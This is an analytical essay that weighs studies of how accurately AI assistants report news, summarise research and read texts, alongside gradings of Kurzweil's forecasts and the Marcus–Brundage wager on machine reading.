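The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test four AI assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025 (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). The organisers chose 30 questions based on what audiences had typed into search engines, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They favoured subjects that most of the broadcasters had covered and didn't consider difficulty. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries then put the questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT (which ran GPT-4o), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Copilot and Perplexity. Copilot and Perplexity didn't let users choose a model. Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

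In all, 271 journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any slant the assistant had added. An accuracy problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included links to pages that didn't support the claim. Accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini raised the overall rate considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly in sourcing. The other three assistants together had significant problems in about 34% of their answers. All four had similar rates of accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%.

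Many of the errors were about time. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died on 21 April 2025. Asked about bird flu, it reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. ChatGPT wrote that the police had reopened a murder case after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began during his appeal. A better search might have prevented the bird flu error. The other two look more like failures of modelling. If Copilot had kept track of who was alive, it would not have called Francis the current pope while also giving the date of his death.

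The study didn't mix in journalists' answers to the same 30 questions as a human baseline, so it isn't clear how many ordinary news summaries would also fail. The raters also had a stake in the result. Broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences, and the EBU (2025) says in a press release that it is pressing regulators to enforce the laws on information integrity. Hiding the assistants' names kept raters from favouring one product, but they could still be strict with all four. The broadcasters' project teams rechecked every significant problem that a rater reported, which would remove false alarms but wouldn't catch problems the rater had overlooked.

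The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, so it could compare its own results across the two. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% (of 362) to 37% (of 237). A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, but the tests differed. For three of the assistants, the BBC used paid or business versions in the first test and free ones in the second, which should have made the second test harder for them. The second test also had fewer questions about breaking stories, which should have made it easier.

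### Repetitions and newer models

The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat the study regularly, but it doesn't seem to have published another international round by the summer of 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covers an EBU event that July, still gives the 45% figure.

*Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes how Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa (PBC), a Polish company that studies newspaper and magazine readership, ran its own version of this test. PBC put 60 queries to each of three assistants and presented the results in January 2026. Markowska, who works for PBC, doesn't give the model versions or say who rated the answers.

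| Answers with a significant problem | EBU, 2025 | PBC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 57% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 55% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 25% |
| Copilot | 37% | Not tested |
| All | 45% | 46% |

Markowska presents the two totals as agreeing, but the rows beneath them don't match very well. PBC also asked about different subjects than the EBU did, and the subject affected the results. The share of answers with a significant problem was 33% for subjects from national newspapers and 67% for those from luxury women's magazines. The sourcing figures, 27% in Poland and 31% in the EBU study, aren't comparable because PBC's average appears to leave out Gemini for giving no sources, while the EBU counted missing sources as a fault. The Polish results are decent evidence that serious errors were still common in early 2026, but weak evidence that their rate had stayed at 45%.

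A test in February 2026 produced much more favourable results. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to draft 2,100 questions over 14 days from each day's reports on six regional BBC services. Each question had five options and asked for one detail, such as the host city of the second round of US-brokered peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. A program marked the answers.

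| Model, with web search | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

The multiple-choice options helped the models considerably. When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search in a separate test, models still got 51–61% right, compared with 20% for guessing, although the news was more recent than their training data. Some questions didn't depend on the day's news, such as one about when a district of Ankara had split from its neighbour. The researchers also had the systems answer without options on one day in April, with three language models judging the answers. Scores fell by 11–13% for the best systems and by 16–17% on average.

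Better models probably explain some of the difference from the EBU's results, but the two studies also measured different things. Suzgun and colleagues scored one fact at a time, while the journalists looked for any serious fault in a whole answer. If an assistant gets each claim right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all the claims in a ten-claim answer are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of such answers would contain at least one mistake.

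The February study gives more detail than the EBU's about the causes of errors. Over 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong source or none. When a system found the right article, it almost always gave the right answer, which matches what Chen and colleagues found with BrowseComp-Plus. Average accuracy in Hindi was 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other services, even though the models wrote fluent Hindi. When answering Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages gave different details.

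These scores come from a favourable setting, since search engines index the BBC well. All six models have since had successors, which could score higher on the same test.

### Questions that contain a falsehood

Suzgun and colleagues changed a fact in some of their questions to imitate how people often get a detail wrong when they ask about something they half remember. Models that had scored 88–96% on the unaltered questions scored 19–70% on the altered ones, and the weakest accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. Noticing the error was a somewhat different skill from finding the right answer. The model that spotted the most false premises (80%) came second in accuracy, behind one that spotted only 59% but was better at retrieval.

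Chatbots did better with falsehoods that were already in circulation. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. NPR's journalists judged the answers using NewsGuard's fact-checks. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot rejected its premise. Across all the questions, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time on average.

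NPR also put the same questions to ordinary search engines, a comparison the EBU study lacks. Chatbots left fewer false stories unchallenged than the search results did, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages left more. Thirty questions are too few to settle a small difference between products, but they allow a judgement about whether someone would have been better off with the search engines people used before.

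The two results may differ because of what a search can find. Fact-checkers write about prominent propaganda, so a correction is often online, but nobody has published one for a detail that a researcher changed that morning. That can't be the whole explanation, because a published correction doesn't always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake images and false claims, and got misinformation both before and after publishing its own articles on them.

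Another approach is to restrict what an assistant reads. The chatbot of ChatEurope (2026), a joint project of European media companies, answers only from a collection of articles that editors put together. It received nearly 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026. The team found it hard to make the model rely on the articles instead of what it had learned in training. They first chose the fastest model available, but it left out details from the articles, so they switched to a slower one. Vague questions also tended to bring up articles from the wrong period. A benchmark of precise questions would hardly reveal these problems, though the announcement gives no error rate and the team was assessing its own product. Many users wanted advice on their own situation, which news articles could not give.

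### Summaries that claim more than the paper

An assistant can find the right paper, get every number right, and still mislead the reader about how far the result applies. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested ten models for this error, four older ones from early 2024 and six newer ones in March 2025. They collected 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading journals, half of them medical, and 100 full medical articles.

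Peters and Chin-Yee classified each original and each summary by whether its conclusions were broadened in any of three ways. A conclusion can drop the quantities, so that a result about some participants becomes a general statement such as "parental warmth is protective". It can move a finding from the past tense to the present, which extends it beyond the people in the study. Or it can turn a description into advice, so that "patients benefited from the therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend the therapy".

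Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already had such a conclusion. The summaries had far more such conclusions, and telling a model to avoid inaccuracies usually increased the number.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
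| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. Twenty of the abstracts already had broad conclusions, so they subtracted 20 from each model's total of broad summaries, which reduced ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 45. But only the other 80 abstracts had conclusions that a summary could broaden. If none of the 20 broad conclusions became narrower, ChatGPT-4o broadened 45 of those 80, or 56%.

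For the full articles, the human baseline was expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which covers new medical research for doctors. The experts' summaries weren't significantly broader than the articles. The models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain a broad conclusion, but that figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, so the difference in frequency is smaller than it sounds. If 30% of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, for example, about 68% of the models' would, a little over twice as many.

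Not all of these changes are mistakes. Scientists write "the drug lowers blood pressure" when the evidence is strong, and readers want to know what a result means for them. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the original made the broader claims, not whether those claims were true. That is a fair standard for a summary, although a change of tense seems much less serious than a new medical recommendation.

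The researchers also note that newer models tended to do worse, though the pattern isn't uniform. On the simple request, ChatGPT-4.5 had broad conclusions in 41% of its summaries, against 65% for ChatGPT-4o, and none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower when the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, was set to 0 instead of 0.7. People who use a chatbot's website generally can't change this setting. Developers have replaced all ten models, so the percentages are out of date. But a model could improve on every reading test in this section and still write overly broad conclusions, because those tests don't measure how a summary words its conclusion.

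### Screening studies for medical reviews

A systematic review tries to find every study on a medical question and combine the results. Reviewers may have to go through thousands of titles to find a few dozen relevant studies, then copy out the data from each. Two people normally do each step separately. Selecting studies and copying data both have fairly clear right answers, so they are a good test of reading systems in practical use.

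Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, built a system that used GPT-4.1 to screen studies and o3-mini to extract data. It kept 96.7% of the relevant studies and rejected 97.9% of the irrelevant ones, while human reviewers working in pairs kept 81.7% and rejected 98.1%. If a search returned 10,000 records, of which 100 were relevant, the system would keep about 97 relevant records and 208 irrelevant ones, and the human reviewers would keep about 82 and 188. The system was also more accurate at extracting data, at 93.1% against 79.7% for the human reviewers.

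The developers ran this comparison and released it as a preprint, so an independent repetition would be valuable. They also had the system redo 12 published reviews, which took two days. In three of them, the system's version gained or lost a statistically significant result. A doctor would want to know which version was right before changing a treatment, and a person has to read the studies to find out.

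### A research agent that reads 1,500 papers

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), including Skarlinski from the team behind PaperQA2, describe an agent that works on one research problem for up to 12 hours. A scientist gives Kosmos a goal and a dataset. Some copies of the agent analyse the data while others search the literature, and they share their findings through a common record, which helps the agent decide what to do next. In an average run, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. At 15 minutes a paper, the reading alone would take a person more than nine working weeks.

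Each statement in the final report cites either a paper or a piece of code, so other people can check it. Independent scientists did this for 102 statements and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The results depended heavily on the kind of statement:

| Kind of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine findings | 57.9% |

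Kosmos was therefore fairly good at reporting what was in a paper, and much worse at working out what several findings meant together. Scientists will usually care most about the interpretations. The last figure comes from a small part of the sample and could be quite inaccurate, but Peters and Chin-Yee also found a weakness in the step from a result to a conclusion.

Scientists who had worked with the developers estimated that one Kosmos run did the equivalent of six months of their own research. People are bad at estimating how long work would have taken them, and the time saved is worth less if someone has to find the fifth of the statements that are wrong. Better evidence is that three of the seven discoveries in the paper matched results in manuscripts that Kosmos hadn't accessed during its run. A person still chose every goal and dataset.

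### Two claims from September 2026

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

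Both accounts could be true, because "helped" could describe almost any division of the work. With the group's findings in its context window, Claude could have restated them, connected them with published papers, or found something the group had missed, and the final result would look much the same. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to check the session records for ideas that appeared in Claude's output before any person had supplied them. The matching manuscripts are stronger evidence for Kosmos, because the agent hadn't opened them. Claude did have the group's findings, so the enzyme announcement is weak evidence that it can make a discovery by itself.

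On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself. It also wrote that people still set its research priorities, so the claim doesn't cover systems that acquire knowledge unprompted.

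People also had to intervene in more than half of the system's successful tasks that ran for four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Feigenbaum would have let people supply at most 10% of what his textbook-reading machine learned. The two figures measure different things, since one intervention may be a single sentence in a day's work. The share of the finished work that came from people would be closer to his standard.

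## Wagers, surveys and later gradings of the forecasts

Few forecasts of machine reading come with a rule as definite as Feigenbaum's 10%, so someone has to judge whether they came true once the date has passed. Several people have graded Kurzweil's forecasts, and others have bet on whether a machine will be able to answer questions about a novel. Their grades and odds are some evidence of what machines can do, but they also depend on how each person interprets a forecast's wording.

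### How Kurzweil marked himself

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded the 147 predictions for 2009 that he counted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning only a few years away. Together these make up 86% of the total. He called 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

Some of these marks were generous. Kurzweil had predicted that people would commonly have personal computers in their clothing and jewellery, and he counted music players pinned to blouses as examples. He had also predicted displays that project images straight onto the eye. He marked this prediction correct because some military units had such displays and a few companies made them, and he pointed out that he had never said they would be common.

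The journalist John Rennie objected to this way of grading in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). Kurzweil had told an audience in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010. Rennie argued that if smartphones and tablets count as computers disappearing, computers had already disappeared in 2005, when many people in the audience may have been carrying such devices. A reading loose enough to make the prediction true means that Kurzweil predicted very little.

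Kurzweil's forecast that computers would read on their own has the same problem. If "read" means finding the sentence in a children's story that answers a question, then in 1999, the year his book came out, Deep Read could do that for about a third of its questions.

Rennie also quotes an earlier self-assessment from 2010, in which Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the book and rated 102 of them (94%) correct or essentially correct. By October he had counted 39 more predictions, and his score had dropped to 86%.

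### How other people marked him

For *Assessing Kurzweil*, the organiser split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Eighteen people volunteered to judge them, and nine did so. They judged statements right about as often as wrong. Alex Knapp of Forbes found most of the predictions for 2009 wrong, according to The New Atlantis.

In *Futurist predictions*, Luu checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions and found 7% of them accurate. A magazine article had cited that list in support of the 86% figure. The list probably isn't the same set as Kurzweil's 147, so part of the gap may come from the choice of predictions.

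Much of the rest comes from how graders treat a prediction with several parts. Two people graded the same ten of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. One gave some credit if most of a prediction was right and scored him above 50%, while the other required every part to be right and scored him at 10–20%. If each prediction has four parts, and each part independently has a 70% chance of being right, then 70% of the parts will be right but only 24% of the whole predictions (0.7⁴).

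According to a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, graders often don't know that a new technology exists, while Kurzweil tends to think new technologies are more advanced and widespread than they are.

*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* was a larger assessment, in which 34 volunteers each rated up to 105 statements on a five-point scale from true to false, making 3,078 judgements in all. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12% came out as true, 12% as weakly true, 10% as "cannot decide", 15% as weakly false and 52% as false. The assessors usually didn't disagree by much. The standard deviation of their ratings averaged 0.97 points, compared with 1.4 for an even spread over all five points.

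| Who graded | What they graded | Correct or nearly so |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% |
| 9 volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | About half |
| Luu | A Wikipedia list | 7% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% |

The volunteers did the grading during the pandemic but had to judge the world as it was in 2019. The choice of year affected two of Kurzweil's predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely. Both were false in 2019 and arguably true a year later because of the pandemic, which he hadn't foreseen.

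### What the gradings say about reading

The 52% figure can't be assumed to apply to machine reading. Five statements were judged false by everyone who rated them, and all five were about virtual reality or three-dimensional phone calls. None of the ten statements that stood out as the truest, the falsest or the most disputed was about reading. The statement that most often left people undecided was about how the brain is organised.

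Kurzweil also predicted that by 2019 most computing would go to neural networks and to genetic algorithms, which improve programs by random variation and selection. He almost certainly overestimated the share, and genetic algorithms never became that important, but he recognized the importance of neural networks twenty years ahead. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought that Kurzweil's errors were mainly about hardware and biology, and that his software forecasts were generally much better.

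Kurzweil's reading forecast had a deadline of the end of 2019. Using tests from around then, a generous grader could cite SQuAD and Aristo to call the reading part true, while a strict one could cite XLNet's poor score on Dunietz and colleagues' questions to call the modelling part false. The strict grading seems more justified, since Kurzweil promised both.

Kurzweil may be right about what will happen but too early in his dates. If he is ten years early, his predictions for 2019 should mostly be true in 2029, and if everything takes twice as long as he expects, they should be true in 2039. His score should rise over time anyway, because most of the predictions stay true once they come true, and nearly anything possible will happen eventually if the forecaster is allowed unlimited extra time.

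Luu traces many of Kurzweil's mistakes to rounding up. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, when the American figure was about 0.2. From that he projected gains of more than a year per year within a decade. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, compares his prediction of over a hundred years with the actual American figure of 78.9, which makes the prediction wrong under any interpretation. Forecasts about machines "reading" and "modelling" are harder to check than forecasts of life expectancy because neither ability can be measured in a unit like years.

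### The sceptics' forecasts

In *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can’t Read?*, Marcus and Davis called robust machine reading a "fairly distant prospect," though they didn't think it was impossible. They gave no timeframe, so there is no date by which their forecast can be judged wrong. Their reasons are easier to check. They thought that no system had broad enough everyday knowledge to follow a story about a lost wallet, and that programs good at categorizing things were badly suited to that kind of reasoning.

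Language models have since learned a lot of everyday knowledge from ordinary text, so that obstacle seems to have been easier to overcome than Marcus and Davis expected. But in 2024, five years after the forecast, GPT-4o still misjudged almost a quarter of the claims about new novels.

In 2022 Elon Musk wrote that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the range of human intelligence, by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it and named five things he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was to read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters, conflicts and motivations, going beyond the literal text. The others were to follow a film, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn mathematical proofs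 written in ordinary language into a form that a program can check. Marcus would lose if a machine managed three of the five.

His main argument was that systems trained on large amounts of data do well in common situations but have little data on rare ones, where people can fall back on reasoning. He also thought that seven years might not be enough to invent the missing methods and get them working together.

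Others added to the stake until it reached $500,000, as Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) describe in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. The writer Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet next to an older one, in which Kurzweil had bet the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass as human by 2029. Musk didn't reply. We can infer little about his beliefs from his silence, since $500,000 is a trivial sum to him and losing publicly might have hurt him more than losing the money.

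In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus raised the bet he was offering to $10 million after Musk guessed that AI would soon be smarter than any one human. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor rates Musk's version of that forecast for 2025 as mostly false, but adds that it is hard to evaluate because AI is much better at some things than at others.

### The Marcus–Brundage wager

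On 30 December 2024 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, accepted a similar bet from Marcus. Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage wins if AI can perform eight of them by the end of 2027.

Seven of the tasks are to follow a new film, answer questions about new novels, write short biographies and legal briefs without inventing anything, learn a new video game within hours, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and convert mathematical proofs. The other three are to write Pulitzer-level books, write Oscar-level screenplays, and make Nobel-level discoveries, with little or no human involvement. Brundage needs machines to manage at least one of these three to win, even if they manage all of the first seven.

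The novel-reading task requires a system to read new mainstream novels without seeing reviews and to answer questions about them reliably, "going beyond the literal text in ways that would be clear to ordinary people". This is more precise than the 2022 version, because a system can't pass by repeating essays about *Macbeth* and doesn't have to satisfy a professor of literature. The wording still doesn't specify an error rate or the number of books or questions.

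A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the outcome. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They are supposed to ask whether a task was feasible at a reasonable cost, for instance $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so they could count a task that nobody had tried. Ten separate systems for the ten tasks would not qualify, though some tailoring is allowed.

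If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Let p be the probability that Brundage wins. He breaks even when

2,000p = 20,000(1 − p)

which gives p = 10/11, or about 91%. That is a very high probability for eight tasks out of ten. If the tasks were independent and equally difficult, each would need a probability of about 89%, including the Nobel-level discovery.

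The 91% applies to the whole wager, so it doesn't give Brundage's probability for the novel task. He could expect machines to fail on novels and still win with eight of the other nine tasks. The figure is also almost no evidence of what Marcus believes, since he should accept these terms if he thinks Brundage has less than a 91% chance of winning. An update to the wager warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

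According to a footnote, both men have promised to give away their stakes whoever wins, so the winner effectively chooses where all $22,000 goes. If Brundage would have given $20,000 to charity anyway, the 91% figure still holds, because he is risking control of his own $20,000 to gain control of Marcus's $2,000. If he wouldn't have, he gives up the money whether he wins or loses, and the odds are weaker evidence of his confidence. The update, however, attributes the odds to Brundage's "strong confidence".

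The judges don't appear to have published a ruling. The closest thing to a progress report is Taylor's assessment of Marcus's prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. She judged him correct, writing that AI could "perhaps" pass the reading comprehension task but couldn't do any four. Her assessment is one person's opinion and isn't based on a test on novels.

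### Probabilities from forecasters and researchers

Metaculus is a website where people publish probabilities and earn points for accuracy. Barnett turned Marcus's claim about novels into a Metaculus question, *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions*, with a deadline of the end of 2029. On 20 October 2024 the site showed a probability of 99%, from 397 forecasters. The probability was still 99% on 6 January 2025, when another Metaculus question, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, showed 83% for Marcus and 17% for Brundage, from 54 forecasters.

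Both figures can easily be right, because reading a novel is one of the easier tasks and Brundage also needs a prize-level task. The 99% was a forecast for a date five years away, so it isn't evidence that a machine could do the task in 2024.

Manifold is a similar site where people trade with play money. On 14 April 2025, the probability in its market *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* was 96%. The market's creator, vluzko, will decide the result rather than Marcus, and plans to give a model a whole novel published after its training and ask it questions about the book.

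Traders on such a market are betting on the judge as well as on the machine. Suppose that a machine will be able to do the task with probability a. If it can, the judge decides "yes" with probability y, and if it can't, with probability z. The probability of a "yes" is then

ay + (1 − a)z

With a = 0.90, y = 0.99 and z = 0.6, this comes to about 95%. A trader who gives a machine a 90% chance could therefore reasonably pay 95% if the judge seems lenient. The creator of a related Manifold market, *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, plans to decide it by "general consensus", admits that this isn't well defined, and has promised not to bet.

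Traders on vluzko's market argued about a short story that one of them had asked ChatGPT to explain. In the story, patients behind a fence chant "10". A man looks through a hole, someone pokes him in the eye with a stick, and the patients start to chant "11". ChatGPT missed that they were counting victims, and the trader concluded that longer stories would be far harder. In early 2025 someone posted the correct explanation from DeepSeek's R1. The story is an old joke, so R1 may have seen it explained, which is a good reason to test models on a new novel.

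Another trader had questioned GPT-4 about a complete short story, asking among other things how the hero was paid and what that meant. The sceptic replied that these were surface-level questions. Both had seen the same answers, but they disagreed about whether the questions were hard enough.

Surveys of experts raise a similar problem. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts contradicted one another. Grace (2016) reported an error in that work, but the forecasts in Darrach, Lenat and Feigenbaum alone range from 1973 to the early 2050s, so the experts did disagree. Grace was preparing a survey that would instead ask AI researchers about particular tasks, such as building a Lego kit from its instructions or working as a surgeon. Anyone can see whether a machine has built the Lego kit, but it would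 be much harder to settle whether one reads novels "reliably", however many researchers answered the question.

### Why the same scores lead to different verdicts

People can accept GPT-4o's scores on new novels and still disagree about what they mean for Marcus's forecast. Most of the argument is over the word "reliably". The verdict could depend heavily on whether vluzko allows one mistake. Suppose vluzko asks ten questions about one novel, and the system has a 90% chance of answering each correctly, independently of the others. It then has a 35% chance of getting all ten right and a 74% chance of getting at least nine.

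People also disagree about whether to judge a system by its average or its worst results. A system can score well on average and still do poorly on questions that depend on the whole book, and someone who wants a reading assistant may not mind. Marcus's 2022 argument was about unusual cases, so he would have good reason to look separately at those questions, and perhaps also at the strangest books in the test.

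Sceptics sometimes change their criteria as machines improve. In June 2024 Marcus added to his 2022 offer that a single system had to pass three of the five tests. He called this a clarification, which was fair because the bet was about general intelligence, and it didn't affect the claim about novels. The wager's requirement that the novels be new is stricter than the 2022 wording, but no system seems to have met that wording by then, so the change didn't disqualify one that had already passed.

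Optimists can make the opposite change, as Kurzweil did when he counted a device as common because it existed. One way to detect this is to give some graders the original prediction and others its opposite, such as "computers can model what they read" and "computers cannot model what they read". If 60% of each group agrees with the statement it was given, the graders are partly agreeing with whatever they read.

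For the mathematics task, Marcus and Brundage have already written down much of what a judge would need. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they limited the task to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, or within easy reach of them. A system passes if it converts 20 out of 20 such papers. This is a severe test, since a system that gets each paper right 95% of the time would pass only 36% of the time. The 20-paper criterion is easy to check, though the judges still have the final say.

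They could do the same for novels if they fixed the books, the questions and the number of mistakes allowed before seeing any answers. Otherwise, each side would know which pass mark it needed.
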